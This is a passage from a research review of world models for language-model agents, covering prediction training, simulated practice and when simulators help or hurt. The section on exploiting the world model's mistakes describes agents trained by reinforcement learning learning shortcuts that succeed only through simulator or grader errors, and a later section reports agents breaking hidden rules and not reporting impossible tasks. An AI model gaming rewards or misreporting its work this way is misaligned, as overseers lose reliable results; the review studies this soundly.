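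Too much training on prediction hurts the agent because prediction and action compete for the same network. With GRPO on WebShop, keeping the prediction weights constant lowered the success rate from 67.0% to 62.8%. Raising the initial weight from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered it to 57.8%, barely above the 56.8% achieved without prediction training.

### Prediction as a separate stage

This competition is more severe when the model learns to predict before it learns to act. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* compares two ways of training the model to predict first, using the same transitions. One fine-tunes the model to reproduce the next observation word for word, and the other, RWML, rewards predictions that match its meaning. The table gives average success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B in τ²-Bench.

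| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on next observations | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuning on next observations, then reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then reinforcement learning | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML more than doubled success in ALFWorld, even though the model never received a reward for completing a task. The agent improved partly because it wasted fewer steps. The share of invalid or unhelpful actions in ALFWorld fell from 59% to 39%, and that of invalid tool calls in τ²-Bench fell from 25% to 9%.

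Fine-tuning on the same transitions made both agents worse and damaged their other abilities. The ALFWorld model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 67.2 after fine-tuning, but only to 74.9 after RWML. Fine-tuning also gave the model no practice in reasoning, because the recordings contain observations but no reasoning.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) avoids some of this damage by combining prediction with expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the agent tries some actions of its own and records the results. It then learns to predict these results and to copy the expert. The paper calls this *implicit world modelling* because the agent doesn't run a simulator when it acts. In a second method, self-reflection, the agent learns from written explanations of why the expert's action was better than its own.

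How much implicit world modelling helps depends on how good the agent is without it. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports that in the original experiments, the method raised ALFWorld success from 78.1% to 82.8% on familiar types of room and from 64.1% to 70.3% on new ones. In that paper's replication, copying the expert alone reached 84.9% and 77.6%, and implicit world modelling added less than a point to each. In τ²-Bench it made almost no difference (43.3% vs. 43.7%). Self-reflection did better on new rooms, where it reached 82.3%.

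### Is the next observation the right thing to learn?

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, argue that the next observation often doesn't state what the agent needs to know. In their example, an ALFWorld agent holding a cup arrives at a closed microwave. The observation after its next command is "You heat the cup 1 using the microwave 1." To go straight to the cabinet, the agent needs to know that heating works with the door closed and that the cup stays in its hand, but the observation only implies these facts.

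Their method, Agent-Authored World Modeling, produces a different text for the agent to learn:

1. Before acting, the agent writes down three beliefs about how the environment works and three questions.
2. A program retrieves three recorded transitions relevant to each of these.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses the transitions to correct the beliefs and answer the questions in a short paragraph.
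4. The agent learns to write this paragraph from the current situation alone.

The agent then copies 32 expert attempts and goes on to ordinary reinforcement learning. These are the final success rates in per cent:

| Agent and environment | No prediction stage | Next observation | Agent-authored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 59.4 | 67.2 | 73.4 |
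| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 84.6 | 86.7 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 70.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 |

The 32 expert attempts were essential for next-observation training. Without them, the small agent reached only 13.2% in ALFWorld after reinforcement learning, compared with 70.6% when it trained on the agent-authored text and 71.6% when it skipped the prediction stage. A model that has only practised writing observations may rarely produce a successful attempt, so reinforcement learning has little to reward.

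Some of the advantage may come from the larger model, which in effect acts as a teacher. When the 7B agent wrote its own paragraphs, its success rate in ALFWorld before reinforcement learning was 52.3%, compared with 49.6% for next-observation training, a difference well within the variation between runs. In WebShop, the rates were 13.0% and 9.1%.

The agent's questions also account for only part of the gain. Cai and colleagues had the 30B model write lessons directly from the same transitions, without seeing the agent's beliefs or questions. Before reinforcement learning, these lessons raised the small agent's success in ALFWorld from 12.0% to 20.8%, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 24.7%. In WebShop, they provided only about a third of the full method's gain. Three language models acting as judges found 80% of a sample of the paragraphs factually correct.

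### Predicting inside the agent's reasoning

An agent can also predict results while reasoning about each action. In the sneaker example, it might write "Buying now would order size 7, so I need to select size 9 first" and then click on size 9. This takes one model call, whereas lookahead needs a separate prediction for every candidate. *Dyna-Think* (2025) trains agents to do this in two stages. The first teaches the model to simulate outcomes while it reasons, and the second trains it further, partly as a world model.

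*Dyna-Think* found that world-model training in the form of critiques improved the agent on two desktop software benchmarks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena. This fits Cai and colleagues' argument, since a critique focuses on what matters for the decision. The paper also found that stronger agents predicted better, but this doesn't show that learning to predict made them stronger, because a more capable model would probably be better at both acting and predicting.

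Rewarding an agent directly for accurate predictions can distort its choices. *WMLLM* (Li, Ran et al., 2026) trains a molecule-design model with the reward (1 − α) · quality + α · accuracy, where accuracy measures how well the model predicted the molecule's properties. With α = 0.5, a molecule with quality 0.4 and a perfect prediction gets a reward of 0.7, while one with quality 0.8 and accuracy 0.5 gets 0.65. A text agent with a similar reward could score higher by choosing commands that achieve little but have easily predicted results.

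### Practising in a predicted environment

The other use of prediction in training removes the real environment from the practice loop:

1. A language model becomes the world model, through training on real recordings or through a prompt.
2. The agent gives commands, and the world model predicts the replies and whether the task is complete.
3. A training program makes the actions in successful attempts more probable.
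4. Researchers test the agent in the real environment.

The last step is necessary because success in the world model may come from the model's errors. A fair test also needs a second agent that had the same amount of practice in the real environment.

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had one agent collect 1,000 successful attempts in the real environment and 1,000 in the world model, then fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent on each set. The two fine-tuned agents did equally well in ScienceWorld, and the one trained on world-model attempts was also competitive in WebShop. An agent trained on both sets did better still in ScienceWorld, but it had twice as many examples, and they did not train an agent on 2,000 real attempts for comparison.

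This result is weak evidence that world models reduce the need for real interaction, because the models were trained on 40,000 real attempts in ScienceWorld and 70,000 in WebShop. Using a world model to generate 1,000 more attempts is worthwhile only if the real attempts have already been recorded or if the model will eventually generate far more attempts than it was trained on.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduces DreamGym, which trains agents with reinforcement learning on simulated experience. Its world model uses the task and the history to reason about each action before predicting the result. A store of past experience helps keep the predictions grounded. DreamGym also generates new tasks that are difficult but solvable for the current agent.

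The choice of tasks matters because GRPO needs groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. If the agent solves a task with probability p, a group of eight attempts includes both with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 34% when p is 0.05. A real environment has a fixed set of tasks, many of which may be too easy or too hard.

The paper reports consistent gains in simulation and in transfer to real environments. It concludes that the quality and structure of the practice data matter more than merely having a simulator. That seems right for details such as wording, but an agent that practises with a false rule may still learn a bad habit.

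*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a method that needs no access to the environment during simulation. A general language model reads descriptions of the tools, the format of their replies and an example attempt, then simulates the rest. One version, Simia-SFT, generates attempts for fine-tuning and filters out faulty ones. The other, Simia-RL, responds to the agent's commands during reinforcement learning. According to the survey of text world models by Li and colleagues, Simia produced over 90,000 artificial transitions from a few examples, with the language model simulating the user, the agent and the environment.

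If a company refuses refunds after 30 days but neither the tool descriptions nor the examples mention this rule, the simulator may approve a late refund. The agent may then learn to promise refunds that the real system rejects. Checking the format of the replies can't detect this error, so testing such an agent with the real tools is especially important.

The simulator's quality also matters. In the Qwen Team's OpenClaw experiment, described earlier, practice helped the agent only when the simulator was a trained world model rather than a general language model.

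### Learning to exploit the world model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a reward, including actions that succeed only because the world model is wrong. Suppose a simulated shop often marks a purchase as correct without checking the size. With invented numbers, an agent might have two strategies:

| Strategy | Success in the world model | Success in the real shop |
|---|---|---|
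| Compare the products and options | 50% | 50% |
| Buy the first result | 60% | 10% |

An agent trained in the world model would learn to buy the first result. Its score in the world model would rise by ten points, while its success in the real environment would fall by forty.

A world model that was nearly accurate for every policy would limit this loss, just as accurate scores do in lookahead. But researchers usually measure a world model's accuracy on recordings of particular agents. During training, the policy moves away from the behavior in those recordings and towards any model errors that increase its reward.

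Agents sometimes succeed in a world model because of its errors, even if they have never practised in it. In Li and colleagues' TextWorld experiments, GPT-4o-mini solved every task in the world model, but only 69% of its command sequences worked in the real game, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reinforcement learning in that world model would also have rewarded the sequences that failed in the real game.

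The same thing can happen with whatever assigns the reward. When a language model graded RWML's predictions from 0 to 1, it sometimes rewarded predictions that only looked good, and the success rate in ALFWorld fell from 13.0% to 3.6%.

Several measures limit the problem:

- Replaying successful attempts in the real environment and discarding those that fail removes false successes from the training data.
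- Updating the world model on the agent's latest behaviour helps it stay accurate where the agent now goes, as in the ScienceWorld experiment described earlier.
- Starting from real observations and predicting only a few steps leaves less room for errors to build up.
- GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting weights slows the move towards unfamiliar behaviour, but it slows useful learning too.

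The first three need at least some access to the real environment. Detecting the problem does too, since the clearest sign is a practice score that keeps rising while real success doesn't.

### Knowledge of the environment, or just more training?

When extra training on predicting transitions improves an agent, the agent may have learned how the environment works. The improvement may also come from more training updates, more exposure to the environment's vocabulary, or practice answering in the right format.

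In *From Word to World*'s warm-start experiment, Li and colleagues trained an agent to predict the environment's replies using 1,000 attempts, then to copy actions from 1,000 attempts, and finally with reinforcement learning. It ended with higher success in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld than an agent that had skipped the first stage. But the second agent also had less training, which may explain the difference. A better control would replace the first stage with the same number of updates spent copying more actions.

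RWML has the best control experiment so far. It trained a model on the same data with the same budget, but rewarded it only for answering in the right format. That model succeeded on 15.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 13.0% without training and 32.6% with the full method. On τ²-Bench the figures were 32.2%, 31.9% and 38.8%, in the same order. Exposure to the data therefore wasn't enough to produce the full method's gains.

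But this control may have provided less training than it seems. Once the model always uses the right format, all its answers earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. Rewarding predictions for matching an observation from a different step would keep the rewards varied while removing the connection between action and result.

EnvRL's experiments include no comparable control. Its gains grew with the number of transitions used for the extra training tasks, but even 1/128 of them gave a measurable improvement over reinforcement learning alone. Hiding the action in the state-prediction task would test the role of the dynamics, because the agent would read the same observations without learning what each command does. If the gain remained, knowledge of the dynamics couldn't be the reason for it.

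A stronger test would use two versions of ALFWorld, one in which the microwave heats food with its door closed and one in which the agent has to open the door first. Two agents would get identical reinforcement learning on tasks without a microwave, but each would learn to predict transitions in a different version. If agents gain usable knowledge from this prediction training, each should do better at heating food in the version it learned to predict.

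## When does a world model fail to help the agent?

A world model helps an agent only if its predictions lead to better actions, and even accurate predictions don't always do so. In a January 2026 study, six of nine agents completed fewer tasks when they could consult an exact copy of their environment before acting.

### Accurate predictions and bad decisions

In the earlier sneaker example, a single wrong prediction about the purchase made the agent buy the wrong size. The model's accuracy would still have been 90% if it had predicted the nine steps before that correctly. Conversely, a world model that gets a product name or price wrong on every page never scores an exact match, but the agent can still buy the right shoe if the model always predicts the selected size correctly.

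Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating World Models with LLM for Decision Making*, make the same point about the predicted values of actions. With invented numbers, their example looks like this:

| | Value of action A | Value of action B | Error for B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.60 | 0.50 | – | A |
| First world model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | A |
| Second world model | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 | B |

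The second model is more accurate, but it leads to the wrong choice. If V is an action's true value and e is the error in its prediction, the agent correctly prefers A whenever

e_B − e_A < V_A − V_B

A world model's errors can change the agent's choice only if they differ between actions. If the model rates every action 0.3 too low, the agent still makes the same choice, but even a small error in favour of the wrong action can change it. This is why BehR rewards a world model for preserving the agent's next action.

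Yang and colleagues add that an agent needs good predictions only for the situations it gets into or seriously considers. They note that AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, became better than any human after exploring less than 1% of the possible positions. Average prediction accuracy over all transitions mostly reflects situations that don't matter for the task.

### Checking, proposing and planning

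Yang and colleagues therefore tested decisions instead of single predictions, using the 31 small text games on which Wang and colleagues had tested GPT-4. They wrote a program that solves each game and confirmed that it worked in 200 runs, because details such as the colour to paint something vary. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then attempted three tasks, with 30 runs per game:

1. Checking a plan. The real game runs the first part of a correct sequence of actions, and the language model predicts the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. It has to get the final score right, as well as whether the game is over and whether the player has won.
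2. Proposing actions. At each point along the correct sequence, the model suggests up to ten of the roughly 800 available actions. It succeeds if the solving program's next action is among them.
3. Planning. From some point onwards, the model chooses every action and predicts every result. The researchers then run its plan in the real game.

The model checked plans less accurately when it had to predict a larger share of the sequence. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini in most games, and its lead grew as solutions got longer. But some long games were easy, including ones about weighing objects and taking photographs. Yang and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the subject matters more than the number of steps.

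When GPT-4o could suggest ten actions, the right one was almost always among them in most games. Most of its failures came at a few critical steps. These scores are a lower bound, because a game may have other solutions that the test counts as wrong.

Models that did well at one task didn't always do well at another. They could check plans fairly well in a game about electrical conductivity, but it was one of their weaker games for proposing actions. Results were least stable in planning, where GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4o-mini was also less clear.

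Planning is harder partly because the model has to choose the right action and predict its result correctly at every step. If it did each correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get through five steps without a mistake only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), compared with 59% if it needed only one of the two skills (0.9⁵). The model also had to commit to a single action per step, and it chose later actions from its own predicted states, whereas the proposal test used real states. Badly formatted answers also interrupted some runs.

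### Agents with an exact simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents decide when to consult a world model. The agents were vision-language models working on four visual tasks: crossing ice, pushing boxes, finding the way around a home and moving objects with a robot arm. At each turn, the agent could either take an action or try it in a copy of the environment. The copy was exact, so wrong predictions can't explain the results.

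| Agent | Attempts in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

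The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 5%, but its table shows a drop of 8 points for Llama-4-Maverick. The reported rates imply 684 attempts per agent, so a four-point drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. The pattern across agents is more convincing than any single agent's result. GPT-5's success rate did rise in two of the tasks, from 77% to 89% in the ice task and from 6% to 14% in the box task, although the second gain is about five games.

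Qian and colleagues also tested the agents on questions about images, with a video generator as the world model. GPT-5 never used it, GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of questions, and no agent's average accuracy changed by more than a point.

The researchers used GPT-4o to help classify why simulation helped or hurt. In the agent tasks, simulation hurt more often than it helped. Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others misread the result or lost track of the goal. On the image questions, agents often asked the simulator to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, the simulator could still produce a plausible picture of it, which made the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

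Attempts with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though this may be because agents simulate more when a task is hard. But when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average success fell in all four tasks, and by more than when simulation was optional.

### Why forced prediction helps in other studies

The lookahead systems described earlier also make a prediction before every action, and many raise success rates. Lu and colleagues, for example, reported large gains in ALFWorld, although they didn't isolate the effect of the predictions.

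One likely reason for the difference is that in a lookahead system, a program makes the agent compare several candidates, while Qian and colleagues' agents had to organise any comparison themselves. The simulated results also went into the same history as the real ones.

The limit on turns may matter as well. In Qian and colleagues' printed algorithm, a simulation uses up a turn just as a real action does, so an agent that simulates each action before taking it would have only half as many real moves. Lu and colleagues counted only real actions toward their limit of 30 steps.

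These explanations are untested, and the two studies also used different models and tasks. One could test the explanations by keeping Qian and colleagues' agents and exact simulator, but using a program that always compares several actions and doesn't count simulated turns against the agents.

Agents can also do worse with organised prediction than with none. Lu and colleagues tested two other methods that use a world model, ITP-I and WorldEvolver, with three language models in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. These methods did worse than ReAct, which makes no predictions, in seven of the twelve comparisons. With GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld, WorldEvolver succeeded on 24.6% of tasks, compared with 38.8% for ReAct.

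### Side effects that no reply shows

Company software often shows much less of what an action changes than an exact simulator does. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage staff accounts, equipment and support requests. The version it used has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are programs that run automatically when certain data change.

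In one example, a user may hold only equipment that their security clearance covers, and a hidden workflow lowers the clearance of anyone who holds more than three items. An agent assigns two more items to a user who is cleared for both. The first assignment lowers the user's clearance, so the second one breaks the rule. A second workflow then takes away items that the user is no longer cleared for. Both calls return a success message that doesn't mention the lowered clearance, the broken rule or the removed items.

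Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks that take 13 steps on average. The models saw only the software's replies in one condition, and also saw a log of every relevant database change in the other. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without breaking a rule.

| Agent | Replies only | Replies and log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% / 2% | 32% / 14% |
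| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% / 6% | 42% / 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% / 4% | 58% / 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% / 8% | 36% / 14% |

When the agents received only replies, most of their apparent successes broke a rule. The log helped, but it arrives after the action, so it can only show harm that has already happened. The agents generally didn't try to undo violations. Some tasks were impossible under the rules, and none of the models recognised this, although their prompt included an instruction to report such cases.

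A world model could prevent these violations if it predicted the log in advance. Gupta and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored predictions by dividing the number of correctly predicted changes by the number of changes in either the prediction or the real log. The scores were 22–32% for a single action and 13–15% for sequences of five. GPT-5.1 and Claude listed far too few changes. One real update shown in the paper produced 88 entries in four tables.

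The researchers call this "dynamics blindness", but the models also lacked information. The prompt described the tables and tools and gave some examples, but it didn't include the workflows, so the models couldn't have worked out a company's private rule about a fourth piece of equipment by reasoning alone.

The same recordings provided a rare direct test of inverse dynamics in text. Given the logged changes, the models predicted the right tool 78–82% of the time, but the whole action only 18–28%. In many of the errors, the model gave a readable name where the software needs an internal ID. An administrator could therefore often use an inverse model to identify what kind of action someone took, but not exactly which record it targeted.

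### Finishing the task without knowing the house

Even where an agent can find out the facts, completing a task doesn't show that it has learned them. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Task-to-Quiz, a test in which agents complete tasks in 30 TextWorld games and then answer 1,967 questions about those games. The questions cover where objects are, which rooms connect, which direction a room is in, which key fits a lock, and whether something is locked or open.

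| Agent | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The agent that completed the fewest tasks had the best quiz score. In harder games, GLM-4.6 completed far fewer tasks, but its quiz score hardly changed. Adding a memory system usually lowered task success and didn't reliably improve the quiz score, perhaps because its summaries lost details.

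The scoring may explain part of this. If an agent never had the chance to learn an answer, the correct response is that the question can't be answered. An agent that gets stuck in the first room can therefore score well by giving this response, even if it knows few facts.

Agents did worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. GPT-5.1 got 36% of these right, compared with 63% for locations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. But the scoring is meant to excuse agents for things they had no chance to see, so some of the errors may come from agents guessing when they should have said they didn't know. Guessing is a more serious fault than failing to explore if an agent relies on its own predictions.

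### The most dangerous errors

When a world model wrongly predicts that an action will fail, the agent usually misses an opportunity. Wrongly predicting success can do much more harm. Yang and colleagues measured only the first kind of error, because every plan they asked the models to check was correct. They say in the revised version of their paper that this significantly limits what their test shows about search.

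Wrongly approving bad plans matters a great deal in a search because most candidate plans are bad. Suppose that 5 of 100 plans work, and the world model approves 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. On average, it approves 4.5 good plans and 9.5 bad ones, so only about 32% of the approved plans work.

Irreversible harm is rarer still, so average accuracy barely measures how well a world model predicts it. If 10 of 1,000 commands delete something important, a model that never predicts these deletions is right 99% of the time but misses all 10. Testers should report separately how many harmful actions a model catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

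How confident the agent should be depends on the stakes. If an action gains b when it works and loses h when it fails, and doing nothing costs nothing, acting is worthwhile only if the probability of success is above

h / (b + h)

With b = 1 and h = 1, the threshold is 50%. With h = 50, it is 98%, so even a prediction that is right 95% of the time isn't good enough.

### When to consult the model

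The obvious remedy for wasted or confusing predictions is to ask for one only when the agent is unsure. Let q₊ be the probability that a prediction turns a bad choice into a good one, q₋ the probability that it does the reverse, g the difference in value between the two choices, and c the cost of predicting. Consulting the model is worthwhile if

(q₊ − q₋) · g > c

In Qian and colleagues' agent tasks, simulation hurt more often than it helped, so for many of those agents it wouldn't have been worthwhile even if it had required no extra compute. A prediction also has no value if the agent would take the same action whatever the prediction was.

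An agent can be confident and still be wrong. If it has overlooked the selected shoe size, for example, it has no reason to check before buying. Among the GPT models, the larger version in each pair used the simulator less than the smaller one, which Qian and colleagues attribute to greater self-confidence. The earlier advice to predict the outcome of any step that can't be undone should therefore apply even when the agent is sure.

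The evidence for selective use is mixed. ITP-I adjusts how far it looks ahead to suit the situation. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it took 1.94 seconds per step, less than a third of the time their own method needs. It beat ReAct in three of six comparisons but lost to their method in all six. The two methods differ in other ways, including memory, so these results don't show that selective prediction is worse. Qian and colleagues suggest training agents to decide when to simulate, by rewarding useful calls to the world model and penalizing repeated ones, but they haven't tested this.

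### When to trust the answer

An agent could use the threshold above if its world model gave *calibrated* probabilities, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The probabilities need to be calibrated for each kind of action, because a model that predicts every step with 95% confidence could be right about 95% of all steps but only 60% of purchases.

None of these studies tested whether a world model's confidence was calibrated. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who varied how strongly predicted costs influence the choice of action. A flatter setting than usual gives the three candidates in the earlier example weights of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20 instead of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. This setting lowered Gemma-4-26B-A4B's success in ALFWorld from 65.7% to 53.7% but made almost no difference in ScienceWorld (46.7% and 47.8%). How much an agent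 should trust the predicted costs therefore seems to depend on the environment.

When the agent can look up a missing fact, doing so is better than estimating uncertainty. Li, Inan and colleagues report large gains, even with strong models, from a world model that reads from the live system before predicting. For each customer-service task in a simulated shop, GPT-5.4 simulated sixteen possible courses of action, and the agent carried out the one that looked best. The agent succeeded on 10.5% of tasks when GPT-5.4 predicted from a single prompt and on 77.2% when GPT-5.4 could look things up first. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the success rate rose from 19.3% to 89.5%.

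### Learning from surprises

After acting, an agent can compare the real result with the prediction and correct its world model. WorldMind, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey of text world models, turns failures into rules, such as that the agent must hold a knife before slicing something.

Lu and colleagues tested a similar memory, which stores real transitions and draws rules from prediction errors. Used alone, it raised Gemma's success rate in ALFWorld from 56.7% to 68.7% (16 more tasks) but lowered it in ScienceWorld from 38.9% to 36.7% (two fewer tasks). When they added a second memory, which records the actions that had worked, the ScienceWorld rate rose to 46.7% and the ALFWorld rate fell to 65.7%.

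This remedy works only if the agent can see that its prediction was wrong. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the agent predicts that the assignment will succeed and the software confirms it, so nothing prompts a correction. They propose that agents predict the change log, compare it with the real one, and try out actions to discover hidden rules. They didn't test the idea, and it requires access to the log, at least during training. Trying out actions is also risky in a live system, so the agent would have to do it in a copy or use actions it can reverse. If the agent discovers its error only after an irreversible mistake, the correction can help only with later tasks.

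### Do stronger agents still need a world model?

A capable agent may already anticipate what its actions will do, which would make a separate prediction redundant. Some results fit this view. GPT-5 gained only one point on average from an exact simulator. In the WebShop experiment described earlier, checking purchases with a world model raised GPT-5's success by less than three points. Lu and colleagues' method added only 4.5 points, or four tasks, to GPT-5.4-mini's success in ScienceWorld. With five attempts per task, ITP-I did better than their method (70.0% against 66.7%).

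A small benefit doesn't show that the agent already knew what would happen, because Qian and colleagues' agents often failed to use the correct predictions they had. GPT-5 still failed about half of the tasks, so it had plenty of room to improve.

More capable models don't necessarily know how a particular system behaves. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 8% of the company software tasks without breaking a rule when it saw only replies. GPT-5.4 was a poor simulator until it could look things up. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in GlobeBench in October 2026, correctly predicted about half of the steps. GlobeBench doesn't test whether predictions help an agent.

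A separate world model can be a specially trained network or a general model that makes predictions in its own calls. The second was enough for Li, Inan and colleagues, whose general model did well once it could also read the facts its predictions depended on. A stronger agent may therefore have less use for a second model that knows how shops or kitchens usually work, but it still has to find out which size is selected, or what happens when someone receives a fourth laptop.
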